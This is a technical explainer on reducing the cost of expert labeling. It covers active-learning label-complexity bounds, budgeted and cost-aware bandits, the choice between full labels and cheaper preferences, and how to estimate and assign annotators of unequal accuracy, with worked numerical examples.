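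Choosing from a whole class of classifiers is harder than choosing between two, because the items on which different pairs disagree may together cover nearly the whole set, as with the 1,000 topics. Earlier general analyses accounted for this with an extra factor, typically the disagreement coefficient $\theta$, which gave a leading term of about $\theta d \eta^2/\varepsilon^2$. This is smaller than random labeling's $d\eta/\varepsilon^2$ only if $\theta$ is below $1/\eta$. If the best classifier errs on 10% of items, a coefficient of 10 or more eliminates the guaranteed saving.

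In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, Hanneke (2025) removed the extra factor from the leading term for every class of classifiers. As with two classifiers, the optimal leading term is always smaller than random labeling's by a factor proportional to $\eta$. Suppose $d = 10$, the best classifier errs on 10% of items, and the team will accept a 12% error rate. Ignoring constants, random labeling needs $10 \times 0.1/0.02^2 = 2{,}500$ labels and Hanneke's method needs 250.

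According to Hanneke and colleagues, the 2025 algorithm isolates the regions where labels vary the most, and their own method for random labels follows a similar strategy. It looks for two classifiers with nearly the lowest error rate that disagree on many items, sets those items aside, and repeats until no such pair remains. Outside the set-aside region, good classifiers nearly agree, so comparing them takes few labels. Two good classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which limits how many items the method sets aside for any one pair. An active learner can then label such a region heavily without using too many labels.

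The "always" in Hanneke's title refers to the leading term of the label count, the part that dominates as $\varepsilon$ shrinks while $\eta$ stays fixed. That term is zero when $\eta = 0$, but the problem with the topics still takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels, so for some classes the full count must include at least that many more. The difference matters for good classifiers. With $d = 10$ and both $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the leading term is 10 labels while $1/\varepsilon$ is 100, so the leading term is a poor guide to how many labels a team needs.

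Zhu avoids the noise term in a different way, by letting the classifier abstain. An abstention counts as slightly less of an error than a random guess, say 0.45 instead of 0.5. If 51% of experts would accept an answer, the best verdict is wrong 49% of the time, so abstaining is better. The team only has to rule out a clear majority, rather than find out which side of 1/2 the answer is on. Telling 51% from 55% takes about 420 readings, compared with 6,800 for telling 51% from 50%. Zhu's algorithm therefore keeps the exponential saving of binary search without assuming that noise is low. But somebody still has to judge the items on which the classifier abstains, so the experts may do some of the saved work later.

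### How close a feasible method can come to the best one

These bounds describe the worst case for a class, and the best possible method may need far fewer labels for a team's particular items. Price and Zhou ask how close an efficient algorithm can come to that method's label count. One of their examples resembles the previous section's search for a faulty component, without the upside-down answer sheet. The 1,024 components become classifiers, ten items each reveal one binary digit of the correct classifier's number, and another 1,024 items each test a single classifier.

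Ten labels on the digit items are enough to answer the question. The 1994 method needs about 160 on average. At the start the classifiers disagree on every item, so the method does not favor the digits and labels items in random order. The disagreement coefficient is about 109.

A greedy method that always labels the item splitting the surviving classifiers most evenly would label the digits first. Sanjoy Dasgupta proved in 2004 that, without noise, this method needs at most on the order of $m \log|H|$ labels, where $m$ is the number that the best method needs and $|H|$ is the number of classifiers. Price and Zhou proved a similar guarantee for noisy labels, as long as $\varepsilon$ is at least a constant multiple of $\eta$. They also proved that getting below an overhead proportional to $\log|H|$ on every problem is NP-hard, even without noise. The proof uses set cover, the problem of finding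 the fewest sets that together include every element, which is similar to choosing items that rule out all the wrong classifiers.

The overhead is modest, since $\log_2 1{,}024$ is only 10. The running time is a bigger obstacle. Price and Zhou's algorithm evaluates every classifier on every item, which is impossible for a neural network with millions of adjustable weights. Practical methods instead measure how unsure a single trained network is about each item. Price and Zhou regard their algorithm as similar to this uncertainty sampling, with changes to make it robust to noise. Guarantees are still possible for simpler classifiers. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives an algorithm that, under certain assumptions, needs a number of labels that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the dataset's size.

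### Gains in experiments

Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) compared active selection with other ways of coping with few labels in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet18, on three datasets, adding 500 labeled images per round until they had 10,000 to 30,000. They repeated every experiment 20 times and scored each method by its test accuracy averaged over all rounds.

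Active selection raised this score by only 1 to 4% over random selection. Pretraining on other data and data augmentation, which makes altered copies of labeled images, raised it by up to 60% with randomly chosen labels. Active selection also took far more computing because the network had to be retrained after every round, 20 to 60 times per run.

Next, the researchers tested active selection with the best augmentation and pretraining for each dataset. Several methods based on the network's uncertainty still beat random selection by a statistically significant margin, including margin sampling, which labels the images whose two most probable classes are closest in probability. Coreset and CoreGCN, which look for varied images, did not beat random selection consistently. Werner and colleagues note that an earlier evaluation by Carsten Lüth and colleagues found the same pattern, with methods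 performing more similarly under modern training and some matching random selection or doing worse. Hu and Mussmann's results, on small classifiers that also started from pretrained features, were more favorable to selection.

The large gain from pretraining partly reflects labels that other people had already collected. One of the two kinds used a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million labeled images. Zhu reports that labeling it took 48,940 annotators more than two years. A team whose experts judge an unusual kind of item may have no such collection to pretrain on. The other kind, SimCLR, needs no labels and also gave a larger gain than any active method.

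The measured gain of 1 to 4% and the theoretical savings are also in different units. Werner and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed number of labels, whereas label complexity is the number of labels needed to reach a fixed accuracy. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate and its error rate falls with the square root of the number of labels. Random selection would need about 18% more labels to match a 2% gain, which raises accuracy to 81.6%. For a classifier that is 90% accurate, it would need about 49% more. If experts charge $50 a label, avoiding 18% more labels on an order of 1,000 saves about $9,000, which would pay for a lot of retraining.

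Even so, the savings are far smaller than those of binary search, which is consistent with Hanneke's theorem. Ben-David and colleagues note that deep networks can fit even random labels almost perfectly, which suggests that their VC dimension is at least comparable to the size of the training set. For $d = 50{,}000$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the leading terms are 25 million labels for random selection and 1.25 million for active selection. Both are far above the budgets in the experiments, so the twentyfold gap between them can't be used to predict the savings in the first 10,000 labels. The bounds also describe the least favorable data for a class of classifiers, and random selection may need far fewer labels on ordinary photographs. Werner and colleagues did not test Hanneke's algorithm, which appears to need a search over classifiers that is impractical for a neural network.

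Selection may also help more in expert annotation than it did in these experiments, because all three datasets had equal numbers of images per class and random selection found plenty of examples of each. If 1% of a model's answers are dangerous, labeling 200 random answers will turn up about two dangerous ones. A method that finds likely candidates could give the classifier many more examples to learn from.

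A team can't easily check in advance whether selection will save labels on its own items, because comparing methods or tuning their settings takes extra labels. Werner and colleagues kept default settings partly for this reason. They advise practitioners to use augmentation and pretraining first, and to add active selection only when they need the last few points of accuracy. Expert labels are expensive, which is a reason to try selection sooner, with a simple rule such as margin sampling that still works well under modern training.

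## What changes when some labels cost more than others?

An expert may need a minute to judge a short factual answer and a whole day to check a long proof. Most of the methods so far treat all labels as equally expensive. When costs differ, the natural rule is to divide each label's value by its cost and buy the labels with the highest ratio first.

This rule can pick the wrong set. Suppose an expert has one working day of 480 minutes. Checking a long proof would take the whole day, and the verdict is worth $960, or $2 a minute. Twenty short answers would take a minute each, and each verdict is worth $3. Under the rule, the expert checks the short answers first. After 20 minutes, those verdicts are worth $60 in total, and there isn't enough time left to check the proof. Checking only the proof would have gained $960.

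The team can limit this loss by comparing the set that the rule picks with the single most valuable label that fits the budget, and buying whichever is worth more. If a set's value is the sum of its labels' values, this secures at least half of the best possible total, because the rule's picks and the first label that didn't fit are together worth at least as much as the best set within the budget. The loss also shrinks as the budget grows. With 100 such proofs and 100 days, the rule gives up one proof to judge the short answers and loses less than 1%. Finding the exact best set is still hard, as it was for prompts with different review costs.

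### Several scarce resources

Value per cost is harder to define when a team can run out of more than one resource. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) extends the bandit problem to this case. Each pull of an arm earns a reward and uses up some amount of each resource, and play stops when any resource runs out. The player tries to maximize total reward without knowing any arm's average reward or consumption in advance.

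Suppose a checking service earns $100 for each verdict it delivers. Procedure A takes two hours of a chemist's time and one hour of a toxicologist's, and procedure B takes one hour of the chemist's and two of the toxicologist's. Each specialist has 60 hours. Either procedure alone delivers 30 verdicts before one specialist runs out of time. Using each procedure 20 times delivers 40 verdicts because it uses all of both specialists' hours. In the ordinary bandit problem, by contrast, a player who knew each arm's average reward would always pull the one with the highest average.

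A linear program finds the best mixture. If $\xi_x$ is the number of times the player pulls arm $x$, $r_x$ its average reward, $c_{i,x}$ its average use of resource $i$ and $B_i$ the supply of that resource, the program is

$$\max_{\xi \ge 0} \sum_x \xi_x r_x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_x \xi_x c_{i,x} \le B_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Its value is an upper limit on what any policy can expect to earn, even one that knows all the averages. The proof assigns each resource a price at which no arm earns more than the value of the resources it uses. In the example, a price of $33.33 an hour for both specialists works, since each procedure takes three hours and earns $100. At these prices, the money earned so far plus the value of the remaining hours can't rise on average. This total starts at 120 × $33.33 = $4,000, so no policy can expect to earn more than the mixture, which earns exactly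 $4,000.

Badanidiyuru and colleagues' algorithm learns a price for each resource as it runs. It starts with all prices equal and tries each arm once. It then always pulls the arm with the highest ratio of reward to cost at current prices, using optimistic estimates of both so that it keeps trying arms it knows little about. After each pull, it multiplies the price of resource $i$ by $(1+\varepsilon)^{c}$, where $c$ is the estimated amount of that resource used and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant.

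If the service already knew what both procedures require, the algorithm would work as follows. With two hours as the unit of time, each specialist has 30 units and the recommended $\varepsilon$ is about 0.15. Both prices start at 1 and the procedures tie, so suppose the algorithm picks A. The chemist's price rises to 1.15 and the toxicologist's to 1.07. Using A again would now cost 1.69 and using B would cost 1.65, so the algorithm picks B. That makes the prices equal again, and the algorithm alternates until it has used each procedure 20 times.

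With $m$ arms, a smallest budget of $B$ and a best possible total reward of OPT, the algorithm falls short of OPT by at most about

$$\sqrt{m\,\text{OPT}} + \text{OPT}\sqrt{m/B},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Badanidiyuru and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than such factors in the worst case. With ten arms and a smallest budget of 200 units, the second term is 22% of OPT, and quadrupling the budget halves that share.

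### When the payoff comes only at the end

The theory of bandits with knapsacks assumes that the reward from every pull counts. This fits a service that sells verdicts, but not a team that is choosing a model. Suppose experts accept 80% of model L's answers, which are long derivations that take 100 minutes to check, and 70% of model S's, which are short and take 4 minutes. With expert time as the only scarce resource, the best knapsack policy pulls the arm with the highest reward per minute, which is S by a wide margin. A policy that maximizes the number of accepted answers therefore spends nearly all its time on S and learns little about L, the better model. Li and Cheung (2026) point out in *Learning with a Budget* that the arm with the highest reward per unit of cost is generally not the one with the highest reward. They also cite work on tuning systems through expensive trials, in which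 dividing a trial's expected improvement by its cost steered the search toward low-cost settings and did worse when the best setting was expensive. One remedy is to divide by cost at first and gradually stop doing so.

Labeling time should still affect how often the team labels each model. If a model has $n$ labels, one more reduces the variance of its estimated yes rate in proportion to $1/n^2$. The reduction per minute is proportional to $1/(cn^2)$, where $c$ is the time one label takes. The team gets the most precise comparison when the reduction per minute is equal for both models, so $n$ should be proportional to $1/\sqrt{c}$. Model S's labels take 1/25 of the time, so S should get five times as many.

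With 100 hours of expert time, this square-root rule gives 50 labels to L and 250 to S. Splitting the labels equally gives each model about 57, while splitting the time equally gives 30 to L and 750 to S. These two splits have the same precision, and either would need 44% more expert time to match the precision of the square-root rule. With 100 hours, the chance of picking the worse model is about 6% under the square-root rule and about 11% with equal labels.

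Kanarios, Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification*, proved that the square root is the right correction when the team wants to find the better of two arms with error probability $\delta$ at the lowest expected cost. For normally distributed outcomes with variance 1 and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, any such method must spend at least about

$$\frac{2(\sqrt{c_1}+\sqrt{c_2})^2}{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

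when $\delta$ is small. With more arms, the gaps between them matter as well as the costs. In an example with average rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 and costs of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, a standard method that ignores cost gives the arms 46%, 46% and 8% of the pulls. Kanarios and colleagues' method gives them 23%, 72% and 5%. The second arm gets about $\sqrt{10}$ times as many pulls as the first, as the square-root rule would suggest. The third gets very few, even though it costs almost nothing, because it is clearly the worst.

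Li and Cheung study the version with a fixed budget, in which the arms' costs may be unknown and several resources may be scarce. Their algorithm divides each resource equally among about $\log_2 K$ rounds, where $K$ is the number of arms. In each round it pulls the surviving arms in turn until the round's share of some resource runs out, and then it drops the worse half. Any unspent amount carries over. The algorithm gives expensive and cheap arms the same number of pulls. This wastes less than one might expect, since with two equally noisy arms an equal number of labels never takes more than twice the time the square-root rule needs. For a single resource with supply $C$ and fixed costs, the probability of choosing the wrong arm falls at least as fast as $\exp(-C/(4\lceil\log_2 K\rceil H))$, with

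$$H = \max_{2\le k\le K} \frac{d_{(1)}+\dots+d_{(k)}}{\Delta_k^2},$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the gap between the best arm and the $k$th best, and $d_{(1)}, d_{(2)}, \dots$ are the costs from highest to lowest. The formula assigns the highest costs to the strongest contenders, whichever arms actually have them. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve the exponent by more than a constant times $\log K$.

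Uncertain costs make the problem harder. An expert often can't tell how long a proof will take to check until the work is done. Li and Cheung therefore replace each average cost in $H$ with a larger "effective" one that depends on how much the cost varies. If one label in 100 takes a full day and the others take almost no time, the average is 0.01 days, but the effective cost is about 0.68. The bound is cautious, but in simulations with two arms, random costs always led to more wrong choices than fixed costs with the same average.

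### Paying to see whether an answer was good

In a live service, every answer reaches a user whether or not an expert grades it. Schur, Lago and Fiez, in *The Price of Knowledge*, study this case with prices that differ by option, and they mention that human feedback is cheap for a short factual response and expensive for a long mathematical derivation. In each of $T$ rounds, the service uses some option $x_t$, such as one of several models, and may pay $c(x_t)$ to see how good the answer was. Its total loss is

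$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[(\mu^*-\mu_{x_t}) + c(x_t)\,d_t\big],$$

where the first part of the sum is the usual cumulative regret and $d_t$ is 1 if the service pays for the label and 0 otherwise.

Schur and colleagues proved that the service loses nothing by buying all its labels first and then using one option for the remaining rounds. The service learns nothing from rounds without a label, so it can move them to the end without losing information. It can then draw one option at random from the mixture it would have used in those rounds and use it for all of them, with the same expected loss. The proof assumes that the quality of each option never changes.

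The remaining question is how many labels to buy. Buying $n$ labels for every option costs $n\sum_x c(x)$ and leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in each estimate, which can cost the service about $T/\sqrt{n}$ over all rounds. The sum is smallest when $n$ is about $(T/\sum_x c(x))^{2/3}$, which gives a total loss of about

$$\Big(\sum_x c(x)\Big)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}.$$

If the prices add up to 10 and there are 10,000 rounds, the service buys about 100 labels for each option, which costs 1,000 in total, and loses about another 1,000 through its remaining errors. Schur and colleagues' main algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, and they proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case when the options are unrelated. Earlier, *Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (2015) similarly showed that a learner who can buy only $B$ of $T$ data points must lose at least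 on the order of $T/\sqrt{B}$ in the worst case.

Because the bound depends on the sum of the prices, a single expensive option has a limited effect on it. An earlier analysis by Aaron Tucker and colleagues assumed that all options have the same price, so applying it here means using the highest price for every option. With nine options at a price of 1 and a tenth at 100, the factor in front of $T^{2/3}$ is about 22 in the earlier bound and about 5 in the new one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

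The number of labels needed to rule out an option also depends on how much worse it is than the best one. If that gap is $\Delta$, ruling the option out takes about $1/\Delta^2$ labels, and each label adds its price $c$ plus the loss $\Delta$ from using that option. Schur and colleagues therefore measure an option's difficulty by $(\Delta + c)/\Delta^2$. An option with a gap of 0.1 and a price of 1 scores 110, and one with a gap of 0.3 and a price of 10 scores 114, so in this example a gap three times as wide roughly offsets a tenfold price.

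In simulations with related options, the main algorithm's loss barely rose as some labels became more expensive, because it could judge the expensive options from cheap, similar ones. One of the two tests favored the algorithm by design, since its expensive options varied so little in quality that there was little to learn about them. Schur and colleagues also tried a simple rule that divides an optimistic estimate of each option's reward by its price, but it did so badly that they left it out of the main charts. That rule also paid for a label in every round, so we can't tell how much of its loss came from the division. The real data in the experiments came from a power plant, not from human judges.

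Reyzin, Saha and Wu (2026), in *Expert Advice with Costly Observations*, consider a learner who can follow one of $K$ experts in each round and can pay to observe others. Observing $m$ of them each round, at prices of at most $\bar p$, gives a best achievable loss of

$$\Theta\Big(\min_{m}\Big\{\sqrt{\tfrac{K}{m}\,T\log K} + (m-1)\,\bar p\,T\Big\}\Big),$$

even if an adversary chooses how well each expert does. The first term is the loss from poor information, and the second is the bill for extra observations. The two extremes are familiar. According to *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs* (2023), the loss grows as $\sqrt{TK}$ when a learner sees only the result of its own choice and as $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ when it sees all of them.

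With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, the loss is 480 if the learner buys no extra observations. At a price of 0.01, one extra observation per round reduces it to 439, and a second raises it again to 477. Above a price of about 0.014, it is best to buy none. This break-even price falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a longer project justifies a lower price per extra observation. When each expert's performance follows fixed probabilities, Reyzin and colleagues' algorithm has a loss of order

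$$\frac{\log T}{m}\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{1}{\Delta_i} + (m-1)\,\bar p\,T,$$

where $i^*$ is the best expert and $\Delta_i$ is how much worse expert $i$ is. The first term now grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so extra observations pay off only if they are extremely cheap. Both bounds contain just the cap on prices, so they promise nothing more to a team whose experts are mostly cheap.

### Full labels or cheaper preferences

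A team can also save money by asking an easier question. Instead of scoring an answer from scratch, an expert can say which of two proposed scores is closer to the truth. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, work out how to divide a budget between these two kinds of judgment. Two AI models each propose a score for every item, at no cost. A preference between the two scores costs 1, and a full label costs $\rho > 1$ and also reveals which proposal was closer. With $n_{\text{lab}}$ full labels and $n_{\text{pre}}$ preferences, the budget requires

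$$\rho\, n_{\text{lab}} + n_{\text{pre}} \le B.$$

The aim is to estimate some overall quantity, such as an average score, as precisely as possible.

The team always needs some full labels, because only they show how far off the models tend to be. If the models propose 6 and 8 and the expert prefers 8, the true score is above 7, but it could be 7.5 or 10. Without full labels, the estimate stays biased however many preferences the team buys.

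Whether to add preferences depends on how much they reveal for their price. In the simplest case, the team estimates an average, picks items at random and has an unlimited supply of items with proposed scores. If a preference removes a share $s$ of the variance that remains once the proposed scores are known, preferences are worth buying when $s > 1/\rho$. Suppose $s = 0.5$, a full label costs 10 times as much as a preference ($\rho = 10$), and the budget is 1,200 times the price of a preference. The team could buy 120 full labels, but the best mixture is 100 full labels and 200 preferences, which is as precise as 150 full labels. If a full label cost only twice as much as a preference, adding preferences would not improve precision.

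When the two models propose the same score, a preference between them gives no information. Dong and colleagues' method therefore gives each item its own probabilities of getting a full label, a preference or neither, based on its features and the proposed scores. It uses a small initial set of fully labeled items to estimate how the final variance depends on these probabilities, then searches numerically for the probabilities that minimize the variance within the budget. They proved that, with enough data, no other method of this kind gives a more precise estimate, and that their method is never worse than a natural baseline, even when some of its internal estimates are poor.

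The method outperformed the baselines in a test on how hedging relates to politeness in online requests, in which GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed the scores. Dong and colleagues computed the preferences from human politeness scores, by checking which model's score was closer, rather than asking people for them. The theory also assumes that preferences always agree with full labels in this way. Experts who compare two scores quickly will sometimes choose the wrong one, which would make preferences less useful than they were in the test.

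### Buying a label before knowing its value

All of these rules need an estimate of what a label is worth. Huang and Pinson (2025), in *How to Purchase Labels?*, explain why this is a problem when an analyst buys labels from many sellers. Knapsack methods require every item's value in advance, but the analyst finds out how much a label improves a model only after buying it. The value also depends on which labels the analyst already has.

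Huang and Pinson compare two ways of setting the price. The analyst can pay what the seller asks, even if the label turns out to be useless, or see the label first and pay in proportion to how much it improves the model, paying nothing if it doesn't help. They tested both with a model of house prices that the analyst wanted to make 20% more precise. Two of the methods for choosing labels were forms of active selection. One bought the label for the house whose price the model was least certain about, and the other bought the label on which several versions of the model disagreed most.

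| How the analyst chose labels | Labels bought | Spent at sellers' prices | Spent when paying for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain prediction | 11 | £4.56 | £10.56 |
| Most disagreement | 10 | £3.89 | £10.08 |
| Random | 20 | £10.08 | £9.98 |
| Cheapest first | 30 | £7.96 | £10.31 |

In Huang and Pinson's experiment, buying the cheapest labels first took almost three times as many labels as active selection and cost about twice as much at sellers' prices. When the analyst paid for improvement instead, all four methods cost about the same, because each 1% of improvement cost 50 pence whichever labels produced it. Experts usually charge for their time, so an annotation team's position is closer to paying sellers' prices, and the team bears the risk that a label turns out to be useless. However, the sellers' prices were artificial, generated from each house's distance to public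 transport.

Active selection did less well in a second test, which involved forecasting a building's energy use with a budget for 40 labels at £30 each. Random selection reduced the forecast error by 12.7%, while the two active methods reduced it by 11.1% and 11.4%.

An analyst who can estimate in advance how much each label will help could rank labels by that estimate divided by price. Huang and Pinson suggest that this rule might have guarantees if, among other conditions, a label's price is unrelated to how informative it is. Expert labels probably don't meet this condition, because the proofs that take a day to check may also be the ones a cheap automatic grader judges worst.

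## Which annotator should label which item?

The value of a label depends on who gives it. In the earlier release example, a reviewer who was right 90% of the time was worth nine times as much as one who was right 60% of the time, and the developer knew how accurate each reviewer was. A labeling team usually has no answer key, so it has to infer who is accurate from how often the annotators agree. The labels it uses for this come out of the same budget.

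### Combining labels from unequal annotators

The simplest model of an annotator is the one-coin model, in which annotator $j$ answers correctly with a fixed probability $p_j$, regardless of the item or the other annotators' answers, and $p_j = 1/2$ means the annotator is guessing.

Suppose a team thinks an answer is equally likely to be acceptable or not. An annotator with accuracy 0.9 says it is acceptable, and one with accuracy 0.6 says it is not. These two labels have probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if the answer is acceptable and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 if it is not, so the answer is acceptable with probability 0.36/0.42, or 0.86. If both annotators had said it was acceptable, the probability would have been 0.93. The first label alone gives 0.90, so the second label cannot change the verdict and has no value to a team that only wants the verdict.

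Each label multiplies the odds by $p_j/(1-p_j)$, which is 9 for the first annotator and 1.5 for the second. Six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 would all have to say no to outweigh a single yes from the first. Under a majority vote, two would be enough.

### Estimating accuracy and truth together

If the team knew the right answers, it could count each annotator's mistakes, and if it knew the accuracies, it could weight the labels. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate both at once. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which applied the method to video clips labeled for boredom, confusion and similar states, describes it as a loop:

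1. Estimate the right answer for each item from the labels.
2. Compute each annotator's error rate against those answers.
3. Estimate the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose five annotators each label the same 20 items. A and B always agree with each other, but on two items C, D and E all say the opposite and win the majority vote. A and B therefore match the majority on 18 items (90%). Suppose C, D and E each match it on 13 (65%). If these rates are then used as accuracy estimates, the labels from A and B on each disputed item multiply the odds by 9 × 9 = 81 in one direction, and the other three multiply them by about 1.86³ = 6.4 in the other. Both verdicts flip. In the next round, A and B match every verdict and the other three each match only 11 (55%), and nothing changes after that.

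*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) measures the gain in a simulation with 1,500 items and three labels per item. With five expert and seven mediocre annotators, joint estimation recovered 88.7% of the true labels, compared with 85.4% for majority voting. The gap grew when annotators' errors depended on the true class, as they would for a toxicologist who catches every dangerous answer but rejects a third of the safe ones. Joint estimation with a separate error rate for each class recovered 88.1%, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. Weighting each annotator's votes by a single reliability score did no better than majority voting, so the one-coin model can be too simple for experts who favor one verdict.

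### When adaptive assignment helps

The team could also use these estimates while it is still buying labels, to decide who sees what next. Theorists at first found that this gains little. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied a crowd of one-coin workers and measured its quality by

$$q = E\big[(2p_j - 1)^2\big],$$

which is 1 if every worker is always right and 0 if all of them guess. To get the error rate down to $\varepsilon$, a team needs on the order of $\frac{1}{q}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ labels per item. Their method reaches this rate with a random assignment that the team fixes before any label arrives, and choosing each assignment in response to earlier labels cannot improve the rate.

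This result assumes that the team learns how good a worker is only after the worker has finished a batch of items, and may never see that worker again. With an expert panel, the team can keep sending items to the same people. Suppose half of a panel has an accuracy of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, so that $q = (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34$. Once the team has identified the better half and uses only that half, $q$ rises to 0.64 and the number of labels it needs falls by almost half. Karger and colleagues agree that adaptive assignment can help a great deal when workers are identifiable and reusable.

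Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, pointed out a second restrictive assumption, which is that all items are equally hard. They gave each item a yes rate $\theta_i$ among perfect workers and measured how easy the item is by $\lambda_i = (2\theta_i - 1)^2$. For $K$ items, the best adaptive and the best fixed assignment then need on the order of

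$$\frac{K}{\lambda q}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{K}{\lambda_{\min}\, q}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

labels, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the value for the hardest item and $1/\lambda$ is the average of $1/\lambda_i$. A fixed plan has to give every item as many labels as the hardest one needs, because it can't tell in advance which items are hard.

In one of their examples, perfect workers are unanimous on half of the items and split 75 to 25 on the rest. The values of $1/\lambda_i$ are 1 and 4, so an adaptive team needs 2.5 times as many labels as it would if every item were easy, and a team with a fixed plan needs 4 times as many. Adaptive labeling has a larger advantage when hard items are rare, but only if the team wants an error rate well below the share of hard items. If 1% of items are hard and the team can accept errors on 1% of items, it can guess on the hard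 ones.

Khetan and Oh's algorithm works in rounds. It collects a few labels for every item, finalizes the labels of items with a clear result, and sends the rest to more workers in the next round. It chooses which items get more labels but not which workers provide them, and it requires rough advance knowledge of how difficulty varies across the items.

Chen and colleagues extend their optimistic knowledge gradient from scoring items to scoring pairs of an item and an annotator, and the policy buys a label for the pair with the highest score. For an item that nobody has labeled, with a flat prior on its yes rate, a label from an annotator with expected accuracy $r$ raises the chance of a correct verdict by $(2r-1)/4$. That is 0.20 for an accuracy of 0.9 and 0.05 for 0.6, so the better annotator is worth up to four times the price of the other.

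A label also changes what the team believes about the annotator. If an annotator rejects an item that everyone else accepted, the team trusts both the verdict and the annotator a little less. The exact calculation soon becomes unmanageable, so Chen and colleagues approximate it by keeping a separate Beta distribution for each item and each annotator. Because of this approximation, they could not extend their proof that every verdict eventually becomes correct. In simulations with 50 items and 100 annotators, their policy beat the method of Karger and colleagues in every setting. In the earlier test on sentence pairs, its accuracy fell slightly after peaking. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the replayed data, which limited the policy to annotators who had already labeled a given pair.

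### Asking for another opinion only when needed

In medical screening, cases arrive one at a time and cannot wait for a pool to fill. Bary, Godelaine and colleagues (2025) designed a method for this in *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts*. It sends each case to the two annotators it ranks highest and combines their labels as in the one-coin calculation above. If the probability of the most likely label is below a threshold, it asks the next annotator. After each case, it re-estimates every annotator's accuracy from past labels, starting from a flat prior.

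Bary and colleagues compared their adaptive method with a version that used a fixed number of annotators per case. On 291 tweets about the weather, the fixed version needed 12 annotators per tweet to reach an accuracy of 0.88, while the adaptive version needed 6 on average, which is the source of their headline figure of up to 50% fewer queries. Online crowd workers labeled the tweets and a second set of music clips, and six neural networks stood in for doctors on images of brain tumors, so no clinicians took part. Doctors probably differ less in accuracy than this crowd, some of whom did worse than chance, so the reduction could be smaller on a panel of doctors.

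Always asking the highest-ranked annotators also concentrates the work on a few of them. On the tumor images, the Gini coefficient of the workload (0 if everyone does the same amount, close to 1 if one annotator does nearly everything) was above 0.6. A ranking that favored less-tested annotators lowered it to between 0.09 and 0.13. With human experts, concentrating the work also lengthens the queue for the best ones.

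In *Cost-efficient Crowdsourcing for Span-based Sequence Labeling* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers marked names or opinions in sentences, and a bandit algorithm learned which workers to keep hiring. Workers were scored against the majority's answer when they agreed closely enough on a sentence, and against an expert's answer otherwise. This saved up to 66% of the cost, with quality about equal to that of having an expert check every sentence. The researchers generated many of the workers' annotations artificially, because most workers in the original data had labeled only a small part of it.

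### Annotators who improve or tire

All of these methods assume that an annotator's accuracy stays the same. *From Novice to Expert* (Huang, Liu and Xu, 2026) instead models accuracy as rising with practice and then leveling off. In one of its simulations, worker 1 starts with an expected quality score of 0.55 and reaches 0.70 after 25 jobs, while worker 2 starts at 0.45 and reaches 0.80 after 50. If both charge the same, giving every job to worker 2 is better than giving them all to worker 1 only if there are more than about 70 jobs, because worker 2 needs that long to make up for the weaker start.

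Huang and colleagues' algorithm fits a line to each worker's scores to predict improvement, and detects when learning has stopped by looking for a change between two consecutive windows of 16 jobs. It then picks the worker with the highest ratio of predicted quality to cost, using somewhat optimistic estimates of both. Its regret grows only logarithmically with the budget. With a budget of 200, it chose the better of two workers 70% of the time, compared with 56 to 62% for four other methods. On learning curves rebuilt from published data on software developers, it did slightly worse than some of the other methods at the smallest budget and better at moderate and large ones.

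The algorithm receives a quality score after every job, which an annotation team doesn't have. The team would have to use agreement with other annotators instead, and a novice who is improving would then look like someone who is starting to agree with the majority.

The model also does not account for fatigue. Bary and colleagues suggest estimating accuracy from recent labels only, or giving old ones less weight. Suppose a radiologist gets 95 of the first 100 scans right and then 14 of the next 20. The overall average is still 91%, but the average over the last 20 is 70%. A short window reacts quickly but is noisy, and the standard error on that 70% is about 10 points. A tired expert also recovers by resting, which violates the Gittins index's assumption that an arm does not change while nobody pulls it.

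### When annotators share a blind spot

Joint estimation treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. In the example with 20 items, it rated A and B as nearly perfect because they always agreed. The same labels could also have arisen if C, D and E were right about the two disputed items and A and B shared a mistake, either because B copied A or because both learned the same wrong rule from the same teacher.

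The one-coin model assumes that annotators err independently, which rules out shared mistakes. If three annotators are each wrong on 10% of items independently, all three will be wrong on one item in 1,000. If they are wrong on the same 10%, they will agree on everything, their estimated accuracies will be close to 100%, and an adaptive method will stop after two labels. Karger and colleagues suggest defining the truth as the majority view, but this leaves no way to detect a shared mistake, as in Chen and colleagues' model.

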